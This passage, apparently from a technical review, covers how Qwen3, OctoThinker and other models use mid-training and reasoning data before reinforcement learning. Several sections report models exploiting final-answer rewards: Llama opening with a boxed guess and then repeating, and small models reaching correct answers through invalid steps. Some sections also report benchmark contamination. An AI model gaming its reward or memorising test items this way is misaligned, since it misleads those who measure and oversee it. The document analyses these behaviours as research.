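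In the long-context stage, three-quarters of the text was between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long. The team also raised the base of the position encoding from 10,000 to 1,000,000. This encoding marks each token's position by rotating parts of its attention vectors, and a higher base slows the rotation so that distant positions stay distinguishable. The stage also matters for reasoning, because a thinking trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens and the first two stages used sequences of at most 4,096.

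The reasoning stage is about 100 times as long as one of OLMo 2's 50-billion-token anneals, but only about eight times as long as all of OLMo 2 32B's mid-training, which came to 600 billion tokens. It makes up 14% of Qwen3's training tokens, compared with about 9% for mid-training in OLMo 2 32B.

Qwen3's five-trillion-token reasoning stage needs more data than a few carefully built datasets can supply. OLMo 2's entire mid-training pool of mathematics has 10.7 billion tokens, which would fill 0.2% of the stage.

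### Training text from earlier Qwen models

The Qwen team used its own older models to get much of the extra text. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images, to transcribe PDF documents, and then had Qwen2.5 clean up the transcriptions. This yielded trillions of tokens of human-written text that ordinary web crawls handle badly.

The team also generated new text with Qwen2.5 for general subjects, Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics and Qwen2.5-Coder for code. These models wrote textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code snippets in dozens of fields, again totaling trillions of tokens. If "trillions" means at least two trillion for both the transcribed and the generated text, Qwen2.5 models transcribed or wrote at least a ninth of the corpus. The team doesn't break either figure down by stage.

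This synthetic text passes on some of the older models' abilities. OLMo 2 benefited from the same source, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated most of OLMo 2's mathematics pool. The Qwen team reports no test of how much its own synthetic text helped. Synthetic text can also pass on mistakes and benchmark questions. The benchmark questions are a concern because Qwen2.5 appears to have memorised part of MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test.

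### Choosing the mixture document by document

The Qwen team chose its mixture "at the instance-level", meaning text by text, rather than fixing a share for each source. It built a system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used those labels to decide what to train on.

The difference is easiest to see in the probability of drawing a given document $d$. If source $i$ has share $w_i$ and contains $n_i$ documents, then with a mixture set by source

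$$P(d)=\frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

and every document in the source is equally likely. With a mixture set by instance, the probability depends on the document's own labels $a_d$ through some weighting function $g$:

$$P(d)=\frac{g(a_d)}{\sum_{d'}g(a_{d'})}$$

Training could now repeat a clear explanation of probability several times and leave out a page of advertising from the same web crawl. This example shows only the general idea, because the team has not published its weighting function or its method for finding one.

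The Qwen3 Technical Report mentions "extensive ablation experiments on small proxy models". In these experiments, developers train small models on different data mixtures, compare the results and use the best mixture for the large model. This takes far less compute than testing at full size, but the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Small models can also perform too poorly for their scores to show which mixture is better. OLMo 2 1B was still near chance on MMLU after 4 trillion tokens, so a proxy of that size would have needed another measure, such as the loss on correct answers. The report doesn't name the measure used. If it was benchmark scores, the mixture would be partly tuned to those benchmarks.

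### Base-model scores against Qwen2.5

The Qwen team evaluated both generations with the same procedure. These are the scores of base models of similar size, with Qwen2.5 first:

| Parameters | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 0.6B | 47.50 → 52.81 | 15.69 → 24.74 | 41.62 → 59.59 | 19.48 → 32.44 |
| 1.5B → 1.7B | 60.90 → 62.63 | 28.53 → 36.76 | 68.54 → 75.44 | 35.00 → 43.50 |
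| 7B → 8B | 74.16 → 76.89 | 45.00 → 56.73 | 85.36 → 89.84 | 49.80 → 60.80 |
| 14B → 14B | 79.66 → 81.05 | 51.16 → 61.03 | 90.22 → 92.49 | 55.64 → 62.02 |
| 32B → 32B | 83.32 → 83.61 | 55.10 → 65.54 | 92.87 → 93.40 | 57.70 → 61.62 |

MMLU-Pro scores rose by 8 to 12 points at every model size, while MMLU scores barely changed at 32B. The models wrote a chain of thought before answering MMLU-Pro questions but not MMLU questions, so better written reasoning could explain the difference. But MMLU-Pro scores also had more room to rise, and at 32B the score rose only from 47.97 to 49.49 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions also answered with a chain of thought.

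On MATH, Qwen3 scores 60.80 at 8B, 62.02 at 14B and 61.62 at 32B, so quadrupling the model's size added less than a point, whereas going from 7B to 32B in the Qwen2.5 generation added almost eight. The benchmark still had room for higher scores, since the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B reaches 71.84. Whatever the cause, the often-quoted 32B comparison shows a smaller gain on MATH (3.9 points) than any other row of the table.

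The published evidence doesn't show whether the reasoning stage caused any of these gains. The Qwen team published no scores from before and after it, and Alibaba hasn't released the checkpoints others would need to measure the difference. Between the two generations, the team also doubled the number of tokens, increased the number of languages from 29 to 119, added the transcribed and synthetic text, changed how it chose the mixture and altered the attention layers. A Qwen3 model trained for 36 trillion tokens on the general mixture might have made most of the same gains, or few of them. As with OLMo 2, even before-and-after scores wouldn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the learning-rate decay.

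### Thinking traces and the "cold start"

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* mentions only "reasoning" data and synthetic text such as questions with answers. It does not specify whether pre-training included long thinking traces, though people often assume it did, and the name "reasoning stage" encourages that assumption.

The Qwen3 Technical Report describes chain-of-thought (CoT) data in post-training, which for the largest models began with a "long-CoT cold start". The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had checkable answers. It used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove problems that were hard to verify or that the model could solve without a chain of thought. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and people checked the answers where it kept failing. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers,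 heavy repetition, obvious guessing or a summary that contradicted the reasoning.

The team then fine-tuned on a small part of the remaining data. It used few examples and few training steps because it wanted to teach the basic pattern of long reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used only 3,995 problems. Over 170 steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

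So little training may have been enough because the base model had already seen a lot of worked reasoning. The model's size or the quality of the examples could equally explain it. The question of why Qwen models respond so well to reinforcement learning comes up again with OctoThinker. Other developers have been more explicit about putting reasoning data into pre-training. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), on a Korean model, describes mixing in fine-tuning and chain-of-thought data from one stage onward, and SK Telecom put long chains of thought into the last stage of A.X K1. The practice is common enough to make the assumption about Qwen3 plausible, though it remains unconfirmed.

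### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies 0 or 1 on each of a list of transparency indicators. Its *Alibaba Transparency Report* draws mainly on the Qwen3 documentation. The first 20 indicators concern training data. Alibaba earned points on three of them, for disclosing the total amount of data, naming the models that generated synthetic text, and stating the purpose of that text. It earned no points for public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, or the shares of different languages and subjects.

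Stanford CRFM did give Qwen3 credit for disclosing its training stages. This indicator requires only a clear description of each stage, so a company can pass without disclosing its data mixture. Readers therefore know that Qwen3 had a reasoning stage and roughly how long it was, but not what share of it was mathematics. Stanford CRFM also found no disclosure of the training compute or hardware, and no training code.

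Among later Qwen releases, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) is the most informative. It describes a model for coding agents, which are programs that use tools to complete a task over many steps. The model's training includes a stage that the team calls mid-training, which uses trillions of tokens and passages of up to 262,144 tokens. Most of the text is natural, including about 600 billion tokens of whole code repositories. The team added as little synthetic text as it could, because too much made the model over-specialised and its answers less varied. The synthetic text includes questions and answers written from web pages and records of agents solving programming tasks. The team also included a little instruction data so that it could follow benchmark scores during the stage.

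The team also published one comparison from this stage, in which a larger Qwen model rewrote web pages as clean, structured documents, removing advertisements and leftover page code. With the rewritten pages, the score on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems, rose from 54.38 to 63.09, and the score on MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages, rose from 36.02 to 48.35. As with OLMo 2's TinyGSM, rewriting existing text produced a large gain.

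*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) sets out an open recipe for this kind of stage. It says that reports such as Qwen3-Coder-Next's rarely explain how developers built, filtered and weighted the data.

Alibaba now discloses less about how it trains its general-purpose models. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of *Qwen3.5* mentions more science and reasoning data under stricter filtering, but no stages or token counts. In its base-model scores, MMLU-Pro rises from 67.73 for Qwen3-235B-A22B to 76.01 for the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, MATH from 71.84 to 74.14, and GSM8K from 91.17 to 93.71. But the Qwen3 team had reported 94.39 on GSM8K for the same older model, slightly above the new model's score. A change in how Alibaba ran the test therefore affects the GSM8K comparison more than the difference between the two generations does.

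The meaning of "base" is unclear for Qwen3.5. On the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen calls the model "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Qwen also says it trained the model on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. One user asked Qwen whether mid-training had included instructions, chats or worked reasoning, since such data would confound any experiment that treats the model as a clean starting point.

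Alibaba's top models are now fully closed. The company did not disclose the training data or methods for Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Qwen4-Max followed in November 2026, also with closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

### The same pattern in other 2026 models

Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Korean company Upstage, comes closer to showing what a second stage adds. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage trained it on 10 trillion tokens of general data, then on the best 1 trillion tokens of that data, and finally on 0.9 trillion tokens of longer text with added reasoning and agent data.

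Upstage tracked the average of more than 50 benchmark scores throughout the run. The average climbed during the general stage, then levelled off. It rose again when the second stage began and slipped a little in the long-context stage. The developers attribute the slip to the shift in data. They reversed it by averaging four checkpoints, which gave the highest score of the run (0.745).

The second rise occurred in a stage that contained no new text, only a stricter selection from what the model had already seen, which suggests that concentrating good data late can help even without adding any. A lower learning rate could have produced some of the rise, however, and an average over 50 benchmarks can't show whether mathematics improved more than the rest. The slight drop afterward is just as hard to interpret, because a model may get better at long documents and agent tasks while getting slightly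 worse at short questions.

Upstage also published the outline of its mixture. Mathematics and code each make up at least 15%, and 60% of the text is synthetic. The first stage therefore includes at least 1.5 trillion tokens of mathematics. Dedicated mathematical sources made up 0.6% of OLMo 2 7B's first stage, so a second stage has less to correct in a model like Upstage's.

Poolside trained Laguna XS.2, a 33-billion-parameter coding model, on more than 30 trillion tokens. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a WSD schedule whose decay covers the last 30% of training steps, or roughly 9 trillion tokens, followed by two long-context stages of 100 billion tokens each. Poolside chose WSD for its flexibility and used a tool called AutoMixer to tune the data mixture. But it warns that a carelessly tuned WSD run sometimes did worse than a well-tuned cosine run.

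To avoid this, its developers trained models of four sizes at six learning rates and five token budgets, and published the kind of scaling law that Alibaba kept to itself. For $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the best peak learning rate was

$$\eta^{*}=10^{4.488}\,N^{-0.4639}\,D^{-0.2661}$$

at a batch size of 8 million tokens. With 3 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens this gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Laguna's batches were three times larger, so the developers multiplied by $\sqrt{3}$ to get about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, and used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to be safe. The negative exponent on $D$ means that a longer run needs a lower peak rate, so a rate tuned on a short trial would be too high for the full run.

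SK Telecom kept the pattern of A.X K1 in its successor, A.X K2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a first stage of 6.4 trillion tokens, a second of 1.4 trillion and shorter ones of 0.22 and 0.14 trillion. The second stage is 17% of the total, close to the 18% of A.X K1 and the 14% of Qwen3. SK Telecom also published the share of each language and type of content in every stage, with instruction data as a separate category. English, for example, went from 73% of the mixture in the first stage to 90% in the last. Alibaba has published no such table for Qwen3, so outsiders who want to build on its work have to work out a mixture themselves. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a model with exactly the same architecture as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its developers had to assemble their own 11.8-trillion-token curriculum to train it.

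## OctoThinker: preparing Llama for reinforcement learning

Qwen3 improved a great deal after a short run of reinforcement learning. Other Qwen base models also respond well to it, while Meta's Llama models respond poorly. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap by mid-training Llama before reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program compares each final result with the known solution. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The most common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which gives answer $i$ the score

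$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that is right with probability $p$ produces at least one correct answer in 16 with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is 81% for $p=0.1$ but only 15% for $p=0.01$, so a weak base model gets little to learn from.

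### The same training on Llama and Qwen

Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied identical GRPO training to the Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B base models. They used about 8,000 of the harder problems from MATH, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

Qwen improved substantially on easy and hard benchmarks, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama barely improved, and its GSM8K score fell. Its answers soon ran to the 4,096-token limit, typically opening with a boxed final answer followed by repetition.

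The reward probably did little to discourage this, because it depends only on the final answer. A model that guesses first can still earn it, and the repetition afterwards doesn't reduce it. The developers had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. But Qwen trained under the same conditions, so they can't explain why Llama behaved differently. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause lies in pre-training, whose details neither company has published.

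The evaluation may exaggerate Llama's decline on GSM8K because the prompts for the base models included worked examples, while those for the models trained with reinforcement learning did not.

### Testing the ingredients separately

The developers then mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on a series of different mixtures, usually for 20 billion tokens, and ran reinforcement learning on each result. Some of these tests change only one thing, but others change several:

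| Factor | Change | Result after reinforcement learning | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics corpus | FineMath-4plus or MegaMath | large gain only with MegaMath | how often the text repeated |
| Short chains of thought | 10% MegaMath-QA in place of web text | no gain | nothing |
| Long chains of thought | 10% OpenR1-Math in place of web text | large gain, then instability | response limit doubled |
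| Instruction data | 1% in place of web text | higher scores after 150–200 steps | nothing |
| Token budget | 20, 70 or 100 billion tokens | higher with each increase | learning rate |

Wang and colleagues present these results as training curves, which show the direction of an effect better than its size.

Like FineMath-4plus, the MegaMath corpora start from web pages, but a language model has rewritten the MegaMath pages to remove noise and improve their structure. Before reinforcement learning, the MegaMath models scored only slightly higher than the FineMath model. Afterwards they scored far higher, and the FineMath model had developed the original Llama's habit of boxing an answer and then repeating the word "Solution". Because the test compares whole corpora, the benefit could come from better selection, rewriting, or both. Repeated training data is an unlikely cause, since a 20-billion-token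 run covers MegaMath-Web-Pro about one and a half times but only a quarter of the larger MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, and the two gave similar results.

The comparison between long and short chains of thought is the least controlled. The long chains came from OpenR1-Math, a set of traces that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated for mathematics problems. The short ones came from MegaMath-QA, which draws on less curated web documents. The two sources differ in their questions and solution quality as well as in length, and the developers gave the models trained on long chains 8,192 tokens per answer instead of 4,096.

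Later 10-billion-token runs suggest that the source of the questions matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues favoured OpenMathInstruct-2, whose problems derive from benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, over MegaMath-QA. OpenMathInstruct-2 has short solutions, so short solutions can still be useful. Part of its advantage may be familiarity with the task, because the reinforcement-learning problems and one of the main tests also came from MATH. A later section examines this possibility. In the same runs, raising the share of questions and answers from 10% to 30% of the mixture helped, but raising it to 40% added little.

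The test of instruction data is the cleanest, because the developers replaced only 1% of the mixture with it. With short chain-of-thought data, this change led to higher scores after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and smoother growth in answer length. With long chain-of-thought data, scores improved after 150 steps but still declined later.

To stop that decline, the developers changed the reinforcement learning procedure. A prompt describing a conversation between a user and an assistant smoothed the growth in response length but didn't prevent the drop in scores. Raising the response limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, kept training stable for 400 steps. So the instability came partly from the training procedure, and long traces do not necessarily cause it.

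The budget test used three checkpoints from a single 100-billion-token run. The 70- and 100-billion-token checkpoints had similar scores as base models, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that more mid-training can help in ways that base-model scores don't show. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule and was at about 91%, 29% and 10% of its peak at the three checkpoints. The later checkpoints had therefore had more learning-rate decay as well as more tokens, and some of the improvement may come from the decay.

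### The stable-then-decay recipe

The final recipe has two stages. In the first, the developers trained Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The mixture was 72.5% MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max (about two passes over that corpus), 10% general web text, 12.5% code and text containing code, and 5% MegaMath-QA.

In the second stage, OctoThinker split each model into three branches and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value over 20 billion tokens. All three branches used 55% MegaMath-Web-Pro, 10% instruction data and 5% general web text. The remaining 30% was long thinking traces in the long branch, mostly questions with short solutions in the short branch, and a mix of the two in the hybrid branch. Differences between branches therefore reflect this 30%, but not solution length alone. Differences between a branch and its first-stage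 model reflect the combined effect of new data, extra tokens and a lower learning rate.

These are the scores before reinforcement learning, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Size and benchmark | Llama | First stage | Long | Hybrid | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, GSM8K | 7.7 | 30.9 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 44.9 |
| 1B, MATH-500 | 4.6 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
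| 3B, MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 55.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 38.6 |

The long branch has the lowest scores of the three branches in every row. The developers then ran reinforcement learning on the 1B and 3B models. At 3B, the long branch became the best of the three and matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the short and hybrid branches finished slightly behind, especially on harder problems. At 1B, the long branch did slightly worse than the others. Base-model scores were therefore a poor guide to which 3B branch would do best after reinforcement learning. By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pre-training checkpoints and found that base-model performance predicted how well it worked.

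OctoThinker matches Qwen2.5-3B, which shows that enough of the right mid-training can make Llama respond well to reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5 may respond well for a different reason. The long branch was also trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Wang and colleagues leave training without such traces to future work.

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested the idea on larger models. They mid-trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of about 27 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code, which raised its average score on MATH-500 and two years of AIME from 2.2 to 38.0. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 42.6. When they applied reinforcement learning without mid-training, the AIME scores stayed near zero. Two other model families, Mistral and IBM's Granite, showed much the same pattern.

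The starting score of 2.2 understates what Llama could do. Runwal and colleagues report a score of 6.5 for the base model on MATH-500, but Wang and colleagues measured 20.8 with four worked examples in the prompt. Part of the gain from mid-training must therefore come from learning to answer in the expected way.

### An experiment in which all earlier training is known

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem of undisclosed pre-training data by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems.

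Each problem starts as a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic operations. A template then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty and the template sets the subject, so the researchers can vary each separately. They count an answer as correct only if every intermediate step matches the graph and the final number is right.

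They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@128 of 72% on that problem. A rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@128 therefore suggests that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

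#### When reinforcement learning added ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder ones, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the model succeeded too rarely to learn, and its reward stayed flat. Reinforcement learning thus expanded the range of problems the model could solve when the training problems were slightly harder than those it could solve reliably.

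In a second experiment, the pre-training data covered one kind of story at every difficulty, but included a second kind only in two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds in equal amounts. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model failed to learn it. At 1%, or 100 million tokens, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems of that kind.

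The threshold also depends on what the exposure contains. In another run, 0.1% was enough when those examples covered the full range of difficulty, and the skill transferred even when reinforcement learning never used the second kind of story.

#### Dividing the compute

The researchers also asked how to split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with $P$ parameters, ordinary training costs about $6P$ operations per token. Reinforcement learning costs $2P$ to generate the token, $2P$ to run a reference copy of the model, and $6P$ for the update, making $10P$. With $N$ problems, $r$ answers to each and $L$ tokens per answer, the equivalent number of ordinary training tokens is

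$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\frac{10P}{6P}\,NrL=\frac53\,NrL$$

Here $r$ was 6 and $L$ was 2,048, the maximum length including the problem, so the formula overstates the cost whenever answers are shorter.

Both stages used the same problems, mostly with 11 to 14 operations. The model trained on worked solutions in mid-training and had to generate its own in reinforcement learning. Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the reverse split was best on those with 15 to 20. Zhang, Neubig and Yue report that combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

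The main text compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, each on 1,024 problems. By the formula, those steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens, about twice the mid-training budget. The appendix matches the budgets correctly, from 1 to 20 billion tokens, and shows the same pattern in pass@1. But from 8.4 billion tokens upwards, reinforcement learning alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training mainly saved compute in this setting, where the model had already learned every operation it needed during pre-training.

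They also found that models sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps, and rewarding the final answer reinforces those steps. This is a milder version of the weakness in the reward that Llama's boxed guesses exposed. Adding a reward for correct steps raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points.

### New skills or easier sampling

There are two main explanations for why mid-training helps. It may teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before. Or the model may already solve them occasionally, and mid-training makes those solutions more frequent and easier for the checker to recognise, so reinforcement learning can reward them.

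Several results on Qwen suggest that reinforcement learning makes correct answers the model can already produce easier to sample. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), starting Qwen3's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, as a later section describes. But these tests mostly involve problems that Qwen's pre-training covered well, and the synthetic experiment also found no gain in pass@128 on well-covered problems.

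The single-factor tests on Llama support the same conclusion. Switching from FineMath to MegaMath barely changed the base-model scores but greatly improved the result of reinforcement learning, and adding 1% instruction data also helped. Both changes probably made Llama more likely to write out its reasoning before answering. But the 200-billion-token first stage probably taught some mathematics as well, because it tripled the 3B model's score on MATH-500 even though the test already showed the model how to answer.

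The synthetic experiment is the best evidence that training can add ability, since pass@128 rose on problems the base model almost never solved. But this could happen without the model learning a new operation. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem with probability $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, and its pass@128 is about 10%. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the probability of a full solution rises to 12% and pass@128 to nearly 100%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving steps the model can already do until long solutions become possible. For long problems, the two explanations therefore partly describe the same process.

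When a model lacks an ingredient altogether, next-token training has to supply it before reinforcement learning can help. In the synthetic experiment, no amount of practice on the second kind of story helped a model that had never seen it in pre-training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found the same in a simpler test, where a model that already produced the target behaviour in 42.8% of its samples could learn from the reward, but models that never produced it made no progress.

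#### Evidence from chain-of-thought patterns

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model*, compared mid-training mixtures on a much larger model, which has 85 billion parameters, uses 6 billion of them per token, and had already trained on 14 trillion tokens. They continued training it on 30 billion tokens, usually one-third reasoning data and the rest general educational text.

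The method selects thinking traces by the kinds of steps they contain. DeepSeek-V3 labels each trace as a sequence of patterns, such as simplifying the problem or verifying a result. An algorithm then picks traces whose sequences resemble those in a small, hand-selected core set. The algorithm also compares how uncertain a model is at each token.

Every model then received the same fine-tuning on 60,000 long chains of thought, followed by the same reinforcement learning. These are the average scores on five competition-mathematics benchmarks:

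| Mid-training data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| General text + unselected traces | 31.1 | 43.6 |
| General text + selected traces | 37.5 | 51.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 12 to 14 points to the scores of the two models trained on thinking traces but did not improve the model trained on general text. Unfamiliarity with the format can't fully explain this, because all three had learned to write long chains of thought during fine-tuning. The general-text model also had problems it could sometimes solve, since it scored 45.8 on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. The 10 billion tokens of traces apparently provided something that the 60,000 fine-tuning examples did not.

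The choice of reasoning data mattered much as it did for Llama. Before reinforcement learning, the average score was 11.8 with MegaMath-QA, 18.1 with OpenMathInstruct-2 and 33.3 with OpenR1-Math. Selecting traces by pattern gave a 6.4-point lead over the unselected pool, and reinforcement learning widened it only to 7.8 points, so most of the benefit existed before reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues describe the improvement as greater "reasoning potential", which they define as the inverse of the expected number of attempts needed to solve a problem. This equals the success probability $p$, because the expected number of attempts is $1/p$. They average $p$ over a benchmark, which gives ordinary accuracy. A model can therefore raise its potential by solving easy problems more reliably, without solving any new ones.

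Their analysis of patterns is also inconclusive. On AIME, the model with selected traces used 3,226 patterns that appeared in correct solutions, compared with 147 for the general-text model. But a model that solves more problems, for whatever reason, will have more patterns in its correct solutions. The general-text model used more patterns in total, at 4,296 against 3,970.

#### Problems that a model has never solved

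Runwal and colleagues tested for new ability more directly by tracking programming problems that a mid-trained Granite model had failed in all 16 attempts. The model solved more and more of these problems during reinforcement learning, and they conclude that reinforcement learning extended what it could do. However, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so the Granite model may already have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally.

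*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a stricter test with more attempts per problem, measuring pass@256 on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score by 18.2 points, while a version with a curriculum raised it by 14.4. Both runs started from the same model, so whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends on how it is done, not on mid-training alone.

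Mid-training can also help without text from a stronger model. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each on its own varied solutions to GSM8K questions. After reinforcement learning, both generally did better than versions that had skipped this step, even though Qwen's scores before reinforcement learning were highest without it. Because the solutions came from the models themselves, mid-training probably helped by making a wider range of their existing approaches easier to sample.

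## Experiments on when reasoning data should enter training

OLMo 2 and OctoThinker both added most of their reasoning data late in training, so their results don't show whether the same data would have helped as much earlier. Late placement might itself help, or it might just be convenient, because a developer can add good data after the first stage without restarting training. Several groups have trained models from scratch to test whether the timing matters.

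### Reasoning data from the first step

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, ran the largest of these experiments at NVIDIA. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The baseline used a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. The other three took 80% of their tokens from that corpus and 20% from reasoning data in question-and-answer form:

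- The diverse set has 336 billion tokens of uneven quality. It is 56% mathematics and 17% code, and the rest is science and general reasoning.
- The high-quality set has only 1.2 million examples, with long chains of thought from strong models. It is 71% mathematics.
- The mixed set combines the two.

All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 4.8 million reasoning samples. These are the scores when the samples came from the high-quality set:

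| Reasoning data in pre-training | Mathematics, base model | Average, base model | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with fine-tuning doubled | – | – | 34.0 |
| High-quality set | 52.6 | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse set | 75.6 | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Mixed set | 72.4 | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The last column includes harder tests, so its scores aren't comparable with those before fine-tuning. Even with twice the fine-tuning, the baseline scored below the weakest of the other models. Akter and colleagues report a 7.4-point gain from doubling, but they measured it from a baseline of 26.6, which appears to be an average over several fine-tuning sets. Measured from 29.9, the gain is about 4 points.

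After reinforcement learning, the baseline averaged 37.9 and the mixed-set model averaged 56.7. On two years of AIME, they averaged 14.2 and 39.6, respectively.

This is good evidence that reasoning data in pre-training adds something that ordinary fine-tuning does not replace. It is weaker evidence about timing, because no model received the reasoning data in a late stage of pre-training, as OLMo 2 did, and because the amount of reasoning text also differed. Pre-training included 200 billion tokens of it, while 4.8 million fine-tuning samples of at most 32,000 tokens hold no more than about 155 billion, and probably far fewer. Even with its fine-tuning doubled, the baseline therefore trained on less reasoning text in total than the other models. It also did so at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixtieth of the pre-training peak.

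Some of the final gap may come from the response format. Before fine-tuning, the baseline's average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro was 7 points below the mixed-set model's. After reinforcement learning it was 26 points below, and the baseline's own average had dropped from 47.1 to 38.9. The baseline probably scored lower because it often failed to finish a long chain of thought with a usable answer, not because it had lost that much knowledge.

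Akter and colleagues conclude that pre-training benefits most from diversity and fine-tuning from quality. The fine-tuning claim is well supported. Across the three models pre-trained with reasoning data, the average score was 45.0 after fine-tuning on the high-quality set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the diverse set. Doubling the diverse fine-tuning data for one model lowered its mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. The pre-training claim is less certain because the high-quality set had to be repeated. Even at 32,000 tokens per example, it would need five passes to fill 200 billion tokens, while the diverse set needed less than one.

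The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) cites this work as the reason for putting long chains of thought in every phase of pre-training and making them the majority of the mid-training mixture. Many of the traces ran past 10,000 tokens, but the early phases used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so the model's developers truncated the reasoning to fit and kept the answer.

### A fairer chance to catch up

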